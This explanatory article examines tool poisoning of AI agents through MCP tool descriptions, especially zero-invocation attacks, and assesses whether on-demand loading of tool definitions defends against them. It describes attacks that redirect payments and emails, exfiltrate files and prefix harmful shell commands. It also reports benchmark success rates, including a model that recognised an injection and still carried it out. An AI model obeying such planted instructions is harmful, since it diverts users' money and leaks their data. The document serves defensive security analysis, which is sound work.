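# Loading tool definitions on demand as a defence against poisoned tool descriptions

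## How a tool can steer an agent without being called

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a user's task by choosing actions. A tool is a function that the model can ask the program to run, such as looking up a forecast, reading a file or sending a payment. To use a tool, the model needs its tool definition, which contains the tool's name, a free-text description of what it does, and a schema of its parameters. Applications usually use up-front loading, which puts the definition of every connected tool into the model's context, the text the model processes whenever it produces output. With on-demand loading, the application adds only the definitions that a search picks as fitting the task.

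Outside parties write many tool definitions, and a model can take instructions from any text in its context. A hostile provider can therefore use a definition to change what the agent does with another provider's tool.

### From the server to the model's context

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets an agent application list and call tools offered by outside programs called servers. Suppose a user connects an assistant to two servers. One belongs to a small weather service and offers a single tool, `get_weather`. The other belongs to the user's bank and offers `make_payment`, which takes a payee and an amount.

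When the assistant starts, it sends each server a `tools/list` request, and each server replies with its tool definitions. In the example in the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply defines a weather tool with a name, a one-line description of its purpose, and a schema with one parameter, `location`, which has its own short description. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are optional properties describing how the tool behaves. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

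The application then copies the definitions into the model's context before the user types "Pay the plumber 80 euros". The model processes that request together with both definitions and produces a call to `make_payment` with the plumber as payee. The application passes the call to the bank's server and adds the result to the context. The weather server has done nothing since it answered the first request, but its text has been in the model's context the whole time.

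"Session" here means the user's whole conversation with the assistant. The July 2026 release of the protocol removed the opening handshake and the protocol-level session, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client may cache a server's tool list for a period the server suggests, and if the server announces a change, the client fetches the new list. The tool descriptions a user read on the first day may therefore differ from those the model receives a week later.

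The Model Context Protocol specification lets implementations expose tools through any interface they choose, so an application does not have to show the model every definition. Copying them all into context is a convention, and developers can drop it without changing the protocol.

Applications also tend to copy tool descriptions unaltered. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a paper for a November 2026 security workshop, examined the code of eleven popular agent frameworks, the libraries on which developers build agents. In all eleven, a server's description enters the model's context with no check on its content, such as a search for instructions, embedded web addresses, encoded text or unusual length. The protocol sets no limit on how long a description may be. Finished applications did only a little better. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling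 and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them and found that five had no static validation, meaning they did not inspect the metadata before the model received it.

### Called, competing, idle

Tool poisoning means placing instructions for the model inside tool metadata, the text a provider writes about its tool. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through outside material rather than from the user. If the provider of the weather service in the example turns hostile, or somebody takes over its server, the poisoned text can steer the agent in three different ways.

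If a user asks for a forecast, the description of a poisoned `get_weather` tool could claim that the tool needs extra information, such as a list of recent payments. A compliant agent would fetch the list and pass it as an argument. Because the agent has called the poisoned tool, the call appears in the log, and a confirmation dialog might show the odd argument.

The weather server could also add its own payment tool and describe it as preferable to the bank's. Attackers can tune the description to make the agent more likely to choose their tool and, if a search ranks the tools, to raise its rank. The attack still requires a call to the attacker's server, which a watchful user could notice.

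In the remaining case, the current task does not need the poisoned tool and the agent does not call it. For example, `get_weather` reports the weather as advertised, but its description also contains a rule that all payments must go through a certain account, with an official-sounding reason. When the user asks the agent to pay the plumber, the model has this rule in its context and enters the attacker's account as the payee. The agent calls only `make_payment`, the bank's genuine tool, with the user's genuine permissions.

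This is a zero-invocation attack, a form of tool poisoning in which the poisoned tool steers the agent without being called. Safeguards that monitor calls to untrusted tools don't detect it. The attack would work even if the user denied the weather server every permission, ran it in a sandbox and required confirmation before each call to it, because the agent never calls it. The only visible trace is one wrong value in an otherwise legitimate payment.

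This technique has several names. "Tool shadowing" refers to one server's text changing how the agent uses another server's tool. "Implicit tool poisoning" and "cross-tool description poisoning" mean much the same. "Line jumping" is a little broader and covers any way a server influences the model's behaviour before the agent calls a tool.

### The first demonstrations

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs first publicly described the attack on 1 April 2025. Their *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning attack" and reported two experiments with Cursor, a coding assistant.

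In the first experiment, the agent called the poisoned tool. The tool added two numbers, but its description contained instructions to first read certain private files and pass their contents in a spare parameter, which the agent did. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded dialog did not show the stolen key.

In its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another bogus adding tool, whose description contained a rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead. It mentioned the change of recipient nowhere in the log except in the call's arguments. The agent did not use the adding tool, since it had no numbers to add. Invariant Labs concluded that an attacker doesn't need to get the agent to use the malicious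 tool. Beurer-Kellner explained on his personal page (lbeurerkellner, 2025) that most clients join all tool descriptions into a single prompt, all of which the model treats as part of its instructions.

Three weeks later another security company, Trail of Bits, gave the problem its second name in *Jumping the line*. MCP asks for the user's consent before a tool runs, but a tool's description enters the context as soon as the client connects, so the attack happens before the user is asked. The attack also gets around the protocol's separation of servers by using the model as a relay between them. Trail of Bits wrote an example description instructing the model to add a harmful prefix to every shell command, and this worked in the clients the company tried, including Claude Desktop. The description also included an instruction to consult the tool before anything else, and a list of questions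 to which the prefix should apply even if the model did not call the tool.

These were demonstrations on a handful of clients, with no success rates. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that the weakness is not specific to MCP or to tool descriptions, because a message that a tool fetches can carry the same instructions. Keeping definitions out of context therefore addresses only one of several ways such instructions can reach an agent.

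### How often it works

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first large benchmark for these attacks. They took 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools, had language models draft poisoned tools for them, and checked the drafts by hand. Each test case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool, whose definition they put in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the context) next to the server's real tools. They then gave the model the request and recorded the call it made. An attack succeeded only if the model called one of the real tools to carry out the harmful action. A call to the poisoned tool counted as a failure, so every success in *MCPTox* is a zero-invocation success.

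The cases follow three designs. In 725 of them the poisoned description alters a parameter of a call that the user did want, as in the plumber's payment. This worked best, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.7%. In 548 cases the attacker disguises the poisoned tool as a background process, such as a security check, and its description calls for some other action before a common operation; the average was 26.7%. In the last 224 the poisoned tool imitates a useful function that the user really does ask for, and its description diverts the model to a different tool, which succeeded 36.7% of the time. (These counts add up to 1,497, whereas the paper's abstract gives 1,348 cases.)

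On-demand loading is a weak defence against that last group. The agent never calls the poisoned tool, but the request matches it, so a competent search would return its definition. Holding definitions back protects the agent only when the tool looks irrelevant to the task.

Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Reasoning seemed to make attacks more likely to succeed. Qwen3-32b's rate was 23.7% without it and 58.5% with it. Models rarely refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had most often ignored the planted text.

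The wording of that text matters. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool outputs, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for their own cases. They hypothesize that a bare command gets lost among many static descriptions, and that an effective one must also state when it applies and give a plausible reason. Whatever the cause, the measurement shows that putting hostile text in context does not guarantee that an attack succeeds.

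*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for more effective wording. One language model drafts a poisoned description, a second judges whether it looks malicious, and a third tries it on sample requests to see whether it triggers the wrong tool. The first model then uses both results to revise the draft, for up to three rounds in the standard setting. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model or the user's real requests, only to the trusted server's list of tools, which is often public. The paper compares these descriptions with MCPTox's handmade ones on the 548 background-process cases, across 12 model settings. The attack success rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9% on o1-mini and from 44.8% to 78.4% on DeepSeek-V3, but barely changed on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

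The highest figure, 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, deserves some suspicion. The hand-made descriptions reached 48.2% on that model in this study, but the same design reached only 1.2% to 6.8% in MCPTox. Li and colleagues also ran each setting only once. A gap that large suggests that the results depend a good deal on details of the pipeline, so 84.2% is better read as "high on some older models" than as a fixed rate.

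The larger problem with both studies is that the models they tested are old. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen3 family, date from the first half of 2025, and GPT-3.5-turbo was already old then. The studies' rates are weak evidence of what an attacker could expect from a leading model in late 2026.

Shaikh and Montaruli's measurements are much more recent. On 22–24 July 2026, they ran 18 models through 11 frameworks and one bare programming interface, testing each pairing on 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Every agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server recorded whether anything reached the attacker's address. Three kinds of text from the malicious server reached the model word for word and unchecked: the tool description, the parameter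 descriptions inside the schema, and the tool's response. The first two are part of the tool definition, so an application that withholds the definition withholds both. The response arrives only after a call, and the loading policy does not affect it.

Overall ASR was 22.9%, but the average conceals an enormous spread between models:

| Model | ASR in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
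| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The choice of framework mattered far less than the choice of model, with nine of the twelve configurations falling between 23.4% and 26.1%. Huang and colleagues claim instead that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. However, they tested finished applications, nearly all with the same model, so their results can show differences between clients but not how these compare with differences between models.

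The 22.9% includes attacks in which the agent called a hostile tool, so it doesn't measure how often a tool steers an agent without being called. In 1,067 of the 2,113 successful attacks, about half, the agent sent the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server itself. Judging by its name, "semantic shadowing" is the attack class closest to the case of a tool that is never called, and it succeeded in 13.9% of its runs. But that scenario tests whether the model believes a claim in the description, so it is at best a rough guide.

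The July results also complicate a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that more capable models were often easier to poison because they follow instructions better. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones are now harder to poison, and the newest resist best. Mistral's models still become easier to poison with size and with each generation. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute this difference to how much each company invests in alignment. That is plausible, but their scenarios come from published techniques, and similar texts may have been in some models' training data. Low success rates for known attacks don't show how well the same models would resist descriptions optimised against them, as in MCP-ITP. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly identified the injection but still carried it out.

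Filtering the text before it reaches the model only partly helps. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. One detection tool flagged as few as 0.3% of the optimised descriptions from Li and colleagues, although a stricter detector caught between a fifth and a third of them.

Withholding definitions avoids the need to recognise hostile text. A zero-invocation attack works without the agent calling the poisoned tool, but the poisoned text must be in the model's context when the model decides what to do, whether it was loaded just then or earlier in the conversation. If the assistant had not loaded the definition of `get_weather` before the user paid the plumber, the model could not have followed the rule inside it.

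## How on-demand loading works, step by step

Anthropic's API, through which developers send requests to its Claude models, offers a search tool that holds back tool definitions in this way. The current documentation, *Tool search tool*, describes the cycle in enough detail to follow a single request from start to finish.

### One request, from the catalog to the call

The application still collects the tool definitions from every connected server and sends them all to the API with every request. The developer adds the search tool to that list and sets `defer_loading: true` on each definition that should stay out of the model's context. For an MCP server, one setting can cover all of its tools. The API rejects a request that defers every tool, so at least one must stay loaded, normally the search tool.

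The API then builds the model's context from the user's message, the search tool and any tools the developer did not defer. In the documentation's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the catalog holds two deferred tools, `get_weather` and `search_files`.

| Step | What happens | Tool definitions in the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application sends the question, the search tool and both deferred definitions to the API | Search tool |
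| 2 | The model calls the search tool with the pattern `weather` | Search tool |
| 3 | Anthropic's servers search the catalog and return a reference, which holds only the name `get_weather` | Search tool |
| 4 | The API expands the reference into the full definition | Search tool, `get_weather` |
| 5 | The model calls `get_weather` with the location "San Francisco" and the unit "fahrenheit" | Search tool, `get_weather` |
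| 6 | The application runs the tool and sends back the result, again with the complete catalog | Search tool, `get_weather` |

The definition of `search_files` went to Anthropic's servers twice but never reached the model, so a rule hidden in it could not have affected the answer. The model did receive the full definition of `get_weather`, including its parameter descriptions and anything hidden in them.

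A search returns at most five tools by default, which saves context. The model can set a different limit in its query, from 1 to 10,000, so the default does not stop it from loading far more. In the documentation's sample response, the model sets the limit to ten. If a search matches nothing, it returns an empty list, and the model can try other words.

Loaded definitions also stay in context. On each later request, the API expands the references throughout the conversation history, so the model can reuse a tool without searching for it again. According to Anthropic's page on the Claude Agent SDK, its library for building agents, the definitions remain until the SDK compacts the messages in which the agent found them, replacing those messages with a summary. Suppose the user with the bank and the weather service first asks for a forecast and then, in the same conversation, asks the assistant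 to pay the plumber. The weather tool's definition is still in context during the payment, even though the assistant isn't using the tool.

### How the search decides what matches

The search runs over text that the tool's provider wrote. Both of Anthropic's built-in methods search a tool's name, description, argument names and argument descriptions. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, lists the same fields. The Agent SDK page mentions only names and descriptions, which may be a less precise description of the same search.

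Anthropic's simplest method uses regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings. The pattern `weather` matches any text that contains "weather", and `pay|transfer` matches any text that contains "pay" or "transfer". Matching ignores capitals, and a pattern can be up to 200 characters long. A regular expression doesn't measure how well a tool fits, only whether it matches. The pattern `pay` matches a banking tool, but it also matches a developer tool with an argument called `payload`. Anthropic doesn't document which five tools the search returns when more than five match.

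The other built-in method is BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades to rank documents by the words they share with a query. Here the query is ordinary language, up to 500 characters, and each tool's searchable text counts as a document. Anthropic names the method without giving its formula or settings. The standard version is

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

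where $D$ is one tool's text, $Q$ is the query, and the sum runs over the words $t$ in the query. $f(t,D)$ is the number of times the word appears in the tool's text, $|D|$ is the length of that text in words, and $L$ is the average length across the catalog. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are usually around 1.2 and 0.75. The weight IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is. In a common version it equals $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$ for a catalog of $N$ tools, of which $n$ contain the word.

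So rare words count for more than common ones, and a word that doesn't appear in a tool's text adds nothing to its score. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the fraction can never exceed $k_1+1$, or 2.2 with the usual constant, however often a provider writes "payment". Long texts score lower than short ones that use the word equally often.

Suppose a catalog has 100 tools, with definitions averaging 40 words, and the model searches for "payment". The bank's definition of `make_payment` has 20 words and contains the term twice, if the search splits the name at the underscore. The poisoned weather tool's definition has grown to 80 words because of its hidden rule, which also mentions "payment" twice. Two other tools in the catalog contain the word. With the usual constants, the bank's tool scores 4.98 and the poisoned weather tool 3.34, while an honest weather tool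 would score zero. Only four tools contain the word, so a search that returns five will include the poisoned one.

The rule about payments therefore makes the weather tool match payment queries. Wang and colleagues suspect that poisoned text must state when it applies. If it does, it will tend to contain the words that a search for the targeted tool would use. The developer can avoid this search by keeping `make_payment` loaded. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used tools loaded, for speed.

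Matching by words also misses tools. A query for "pay" finds nothing in a description that speaks only of "transferring funds", and whether "payments" matches "payment" depends on how the search engine handles word endings. Embedding search deals with this. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever compares the query's embedding $q$ with each tool's embedding $d$, usually by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

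$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The retriever then returns the $k$ tools with the highest values.

An embedding search finds some similarity between every tool and every query, so without a minimum score it always returns $k$ tools, however poor the matches. With six tools in the catalog and $k=5$, it returns five of the six for any query. A regular expression search returns nothing if no tool matches, and BM25 gives a score of zero to tools that share no word with the query.

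Anthropic has no built-in embedding search, but a developer can write one as an ordinary tool that returns references, which the API expands in the same way. The developer can then choose what text to index. For example, a company could index its own one-line summary of each tool, so that the providers' descriptions would not affect the ranking. The API would still load the provider's full definition of every selected tool, unless the company rewrote that as well.

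### How other agents do it

OpenAI's version relies less on a search engine. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends that developers group functions into namespaces, each with a name and description, such as `crm` for customer-management tools. An MCP server also works as a group. The model starts with only the name and description of each group and uses them to decide which group to open. In the documentation's example, the search call contains only the path `crm`, with no keywords, and the reply contains the one function in that group that the developer had deferred.

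That is OpenAI's hosted mode, in which OpenAI's servers look up the tools. In the client-executed mode, the model produces a search request and stops. The developer's application then searches by any method the developer chooses and returns the definitions, which can include tools that were not part of the original request.

In both modes, the loaded definitions go at the end of the context, so the model's provider can reuse its stored computation for the unchanged text before them instead of processing the whole conversation again for each new tool. Loaded tools stay available in later turns. A developer can remove one by editing the earlier search result, but the provider can then no longer reuse its stored computation from that point on.

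*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026, gives the best account of agents whose developers have described them in less detail. In its April edition, only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deferred tool definitions. By July, OpenAI's Codex, Nous Research's Hermes and the open-source agent OpenCode had their own versions.

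| Agent | What it holds back | How the model finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | All but a core subset of its 43 built-in tools, among others | Keyword search, or selection by exact name |
| Codex | Tools from MCP servers, by default | BM25 search over tool definitions |
| Hermes | Tools from MCP servers and plugins | BM25 search through three "bridge" tools |
| OpenCode | The bodies of skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) | Choice from a list of names and descriptions |
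| OpenCode, experimental code mode | Tools from MCP servers | Scripts that the model writes and runs against the catalog |

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so Barbaste and colleagues read a circulating snapshot of it, which makes that row less certain than the others. The Hermes row agrees with Nous Research's *Tool Search*, which describes the feature as opt-in. One of the three bridge tools searches the catalog, another fetches a single tool's description, and the third calls that tool. The basic file, terminal and web tools stay loaded.

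The study also found that Mistral's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, has a setting called `defer_mcp` that sounds like on-demand loading but only postpones the connection to MCP servers so that the program starts faster. Once the servers have connected, every definition goes into the model's context, as under up-front loading.

### Search, filter or code

Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of thirteen open-source coding agents, calls tool discovery static if an agent registers all its tools at startup, and dynamic if it loads, registers or assembles them as it runs. That division is sensible for describing software, but the name "dynamic" covers at least three designs that give an attacker different openings.

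The oldest design is a filter that runs once, before the model starts. The application compares the user's request with the catalog and gives the model only the definitions that match best. Academic work on tool retrieval began this way in 2023. In *Gorilla*, Patil and colleagues trained a model to write API calls and tested it with a retriever that added the relevant documentation to the user's request. In *ToolLLM*, Qin and colleagues collected more than 16,000 APIs and trained an embedding model to choose suitable ones for each instruction.

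This kind of filter uses only the user's own words as its query, so hostile text elsewhere in the conversation can't change what the retriever looks for, though it can still change how well the attacker's tool matches. But the request may not mention what the task will need. "Sort out Friday's trip" doesn't mention a calendar, an airline or an expenses system, and a model that lacks the right tool halfway through can't ask for it. A developer can also filter by hand. GitHub lets the author of a custom agent list its tools by name, which suits an agent that does one job.

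In agent-run search, the model itself requests the tools it needs. This is the main idea of *MCP-Zero*, a 2025 research system. As Schlapbach (2026) describes it in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, the model identifies a capability it lacks and requests it. The system then narrows the catalog to likely servers and ranks their tools by similarity of meaning to the request.

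The model can search again whenever the task changes, which is a clear advantage over filtering the tools only once. But it writes each query based on everything in its context, including web pages and tool results, so an attacker who has planted text in one of those could try to make the model search for a particular tool. Each new search can also add definitions, which accumulate over a long conversation.

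In the third design, code execution, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and the program runs in a sandbox, a separate environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The sandbox holds the tool definitions as files or as a searchable catalog, and the model opens the ones it needs. OpenCode's experimental mode works this way. OpenClaw, an agent that connects to chat channels and other services, has an experimental tool search that uses a code mode by default and falls back to ordinary search tools if the sandboxed process cannot start.

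On-demand loading is easy to confuse with programmatic tool calling, in which Claude writes a script that calls several tools and returns only the final result. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) announced this feature alongside tool search. Programmatic tool calling keeps tool results out of the context but doesn't by itself keep definitions out, so developers who want to keep out both have to turn on tool search as well.

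In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared code execution with the usual method of calling MCP tools one at a time. They gave both kinds of agent the same 34 tasks on ten real MCP servers, with each task needing one to three servers. They tested each kind with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Three judges based on GPT-4o scored how well each agent did.

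The code-writing agent used fewer tokens, took less time on average and needed far fewer turns, often one where the ordinary agent needed dozens. The quality of its work was about the same in most settings but fell on some of the three-server tasks, where its program had missed a condition that an agent working step by step could have noticed and corrected. It also had more unusually slow runs, which Felendler and colleagues attribute mainly to time spent looking for tools among many servers.

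The security results were worse. Felendler and colleagues listed sixteen classes of attack, covering the process from when the agent searches for tools to when its program runs. Two of them target the search. The agent searches by listing folders and files, and the server's provider chooses the file and tool names. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a name, which the model reads before it opens any definition.

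They tried four attacks, each with a database server that they controlled:

- A file with a name that urged the agent to read it before planning, and an instruction inside, led the agent to reverse the user's question. It returned the people who did not have access to a door, and reported success.
- A tool description required a follow-up call that broke the database connection, and the agent rewrote its program over and over without finishing.
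- A tool returned another person's passkey, which the program passed straight into its next query, so the answer was about the wrong person.
- An error message contained an instruction to create an administrator account, and the agent wrote it into its next attempt.

The file-name and description attacks also worked on the ordinary agent. The passkey and error-message attacks worked only on the agent that wrote code. With that agent, a tool's output can enter a running program without a model checking it first, and the agent responds to an error by writing a new program.

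Loading definitions from files protects only partly against poisoned ones. A definition in a file that the agent never opens stays out of context, as a deferred tool does under agent-run search. The agent still sees the names, though, and the sandbox did not help because none of the four attacks needed to escape it. The paper gives no success rates, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it shows that these routes exist but gives little evidence of how often they would work on a current model. Felendler and colleagues blocked all four attacks with a set of defences that included a second model, which checked the names and descriptions for instructions before the agent wrote any code. They did not test the defences against an attacker who knew about them.

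### What the vendors built it for

Anthropic gave two reasons for releasing tool search. Definitions from a handful of servers can use up much of the context before any work begins, and models pick the wrong tool more often when there are many. The other vendors later gave much the same reasons. In his commit message for Codex, *feat: search_tool*, Anton Panasenko gives the goal as less "context pollution" and more relevant tool choices. OpenAI, whose general version was available by March 2026, cites tokens, cost and speed. GitHub cites wasted context and poorer tool selection, and Nous Research cites context.

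None of them presents tool search as a defence against poisoned definitions. OpenAI's page comes closest to the subject, but its warning is about a risk of on-demand loading. When an application uses the client-executed mode to bring in tools that were not in the original request, OpenAI tells developers to check the schemas carefully and "only expose trusted tool definitions". Loading on demand can give a model tools that nobody had reviewed when the conversation began. OpenClaw applies its access rules to the catalog before any search takes place. This is a real safeguard, but it would work equally well with up-front loading.

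Anthropic tells developers to put common keywords in tool descriptions so that searches find the tools, and this advice works equally well for a hostile provider. When an individual function is deferred, OpenAI leaves its name and description in the model's context and mostly holds back the parameter schema. This is a reasonable way to save tokens, since schemas can be long, but it does very little against tool poisoning because an attacker would usually put the instructions in the description.

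## What third-party text the model still reads

Claude Code holds back more than OpenAI's API does. By default, it defers every tool from an MCP server. According to Anthropic's documentation, only tool names and server instructions load when a session starts. But providers write both, and they have several other ways to get text to the model before a search selects any of their tools.

### Tools that load anyway

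In Claude Code, a server's author can exempt a tool from deferral by adding the property `anthropic/alwaysLoad` to the tool's entry in the list the server sends. Claude Code then loads the tool's full definition from the start. If the author of the weather service from the earlier example turned hostile, they could mark `get_weather` this way. The tool's rule about payments would then be in context when the user paid the plumber, even if the user had never asked for a forecast.

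The user can overrule the author by setting `alwaysLoad` to `false` for that server, which keeps all of its tools behind the search. If the user leaves the setting out, the author's mark applies. The override needs version 2.1.287 or later, and the user has to add it to each server's entry. Anyone who wants to use Claude Code's tool search as a defence against a hostile provider therefore has to change a default first.

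Other people can also exempt tools from on-demand loading. A project's developers can set the same option to `true` in the configuration file they share through their code repository, which loads a whole server up front. In an interactive session, the user normally has to approve a server from that file, but a non-interactive run loads it without approval. Anthropic notes that a plugin in the Agent SDK can also contain a modification that loads a tool up front. In Copilot CLI, the user can exempt a server by setting its `deferTools` option to "never". According to GitHub, Copilot CLI also immediately loads any tools that a custom agent lists by name.

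With Anthropic's API, the developer decides which tools stay loaded. Anthropic recommends keeping the most used ones loaded, a criterion that doesn't depend on how trustworthy their providers are. If one of those tools comes from a third party, its text is in context for every task.

### Server instructions and summaries

Server instructions are a free-text field in which an MCP server describes itself as a whole. Claude Code loads them for each connected server and cuts them off at 4,096 characters by default, or nearly 700 English words. The limit was half that until recently.

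Anthropic advises server authors to use the instructions field to explain what their tools are for and when Claude should search for them. The field is meant to influence the model before any tool has loaded. For example, the instructions of Anthropic's own documentation server tell the model to prefer information from that server over what it already knows. That is harmless, but a hostile provider could write a similar sentence about payments. This would be a zero-invocation attack that required no poisoned tool, and deferral would not prevent it because deferral does not affect this field. None of the success rates quoted earlier come from attacks in this field, so they are only a rough guide to how well such an attack would work.

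A user can set an environment variable that applies one length limit to both server instructions and tool descriptions. The limit also truncates legitimate descriptions, and a harmful rule of a sentence or two may still fit within it.

With OpenAI's API, the equivalent text is the name and description of each namespace or MCP server. OpenAI recommends keeping that description to a short overview and putting the detail in the descriptions of the deferred functions. Developers can control what the model receives here by writing the overview themselves, but if they copy a server's own description, the model still reads third-party text.

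A summary of the catalog may also contain third-party text, depending on who writes it. Anthropic suggests adding a line to the system prompt that lists the kinds of tools available, such as "You can search for tools to interact with Slack, GitHub, and Jira." The developer writes that line, so it contains no text from the providers. Copilot CLI's agent can see that the deferred tools exist and roughly what they are for, but GitHub doesn't document where that information comes from. If it comes from the providers' descriptions, part of a poisoned description could reach the model without a search.

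### Text that arrives during the session

Tool output enters the context after every call, whether or not tool definitions are loaded on demand. By default, Claude Code keeps a text result of up to 50,000 characters in the conversation, twelve times the limit on server instructions, and saves longer ones to a file that the model can open. A server's author can raise the threshold for a tool to as much as 500,000 characters. The hostile weather service can therefore send far more text in response to one forecast request than its description could hold. An honest server can also pass on text written by a stranger, and Anthropic warns that servers which fetch outside content can expose users to prompt injection.

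When a server announces a change to its tool list during the session, Claude Code refreshes the list automatically. According to *Deferred Tool Loading in Claude Code*, an independent blog post, the program compares the available deferred tools before each turn with those it has already announced to the model, and sends a message if anything has changed. If that is right, a provider can choose when a new tool name reaches the model.

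On-demand loading also adds a channel through which third-party text could reach the model. With tool search on, Claude Code tells the model which servers failed to connect and the connection error, and repeats this whenever a search finds no matching tool. Without tool search, it tells the model nothing about failed connections. It is unclear how much of that error a server can write. In its quickstart guide, Anthropic says the status shown to the user can include error text from the server, but not whether the model gets the same text.

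Finally, Claude Code lets a server push messages into a session, for example from a chat service. The user must enable this with a startup flag, so it is a much smaller concern than the channels open by default.

### When everything loads up front

Tool search requires an extra exchange with the model, so some products skip it when there are few tools. Copilot CLI counts the tools each time the user enters a prompt and loads every definition if there are fewer than roughly 30. The 45 servers in MCPTox offered about eight tools each on average. A user with three servers of that size would have about 24 tools, and all their definitions would be in context, including those of idle tools. A fourth server would bring the total to about 31, and tool search would probably switch on.

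Claude Code has a similar opt-in mode. According to Anthropic, setting `ENABLE_TOOL_SEARCH=auto` makes it load all deferrable definitions up front if they total less than 10% of the model's context window, and defer all of them otherwise. Users can change the percentage.

According to Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*, the total in the Agent SDK's version of this mode covers every MCP tool from every server, except those marked to load always, plus the built-in tools that load on demand. By the guide's estimate, 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 each. In a 200,000-token window, the threshold is 20,000 tokens, so tool search would start at 50 to 100 tools. In a million-token window, it would start at 250 to 500. A user who switches to a model with a larger window could lose deferral without changing anything else.

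The assistant with the bank and the weather service has two outside tools. Claude Code would defer both by default, but in automatic mode it would load both definitions up front, as would Copilot CLI. Anthropic also recommends ordinary tool calling to API developers who have fewer than ten tools. That makes sense for cost and speed, but a zero-invocation attack needs only one poisoned definition, which even a small catalog can contain.

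Deferral also depends on the model, the platform and the configuration:

| Product | Other cases in which definitions load up front |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Models older than Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5 (on Google Cloud, models older than the 4.5 generation) |
| Claude Code | Microsoft Foundry deployments hosted on Azure |
| Claude Code | Sessions with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law |
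| Claude Code | The user denies the search tool or, in most cases, turns off experimental features |
| Copilot CLI | Models outside its supported list, including Claude Haiku and GPT models before GPT-5.4 |
| OpenAI's Responses API | The developer has not marked the tools for deferral, or the model is older than GPT-5.4 |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Functions that the developer has not marked; MCP tools, if the model or its provider doesn't support tool search |

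Claude Code defers tool definitions for Claude Haiku 4.5 but Copilot CLI does not, so the model an agent runs on doesn't determine whether they are deferred.

Many companies also send their requests through a gateway, a proxy server between the program and the model's provider. Before version 2.1.304, Claude Code turned tool search off behind a gateway unless the user had set it explicitly, because most proxies did not pass on the references that tool search relies on. Now it is on by default. If the gateway rejects a request, recent versions can resend it with every MCP tool loaded up front, and Claude Code tries tool search again later. When the resend works, nothing appears on the screen, so a user can lose deferral for part of a session without knowing it, though the `/context` command labels deferred tools.

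### How much one search can load

In Anthropic's API, a tool search returns five results by default, but the model can raise that limit to as many as 10,000, which is also the maximum number of deferred tools in a request. A single search with a high limit and a pattern that matches every tool could therefore load the whole catalog, if it fits in the context window. A catalog of 100 tools at 200 to 400 tokens each would take 20,000 to 40,000 tokens, which fits easily.

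Ordinary tasks rarely require a model to do this, though hostile text already in its context could prompt it to. A developer who wants a firm cap can write a custom search tool that returns as few references as they like.

Naming tools consistently can also make searches broader. Anthropic recommends giving related tools a shared prefix, such as `github_`, so that one search matches the whole group. This reduces the number of searches but also loads tools the task doesn't need, up to the limit.

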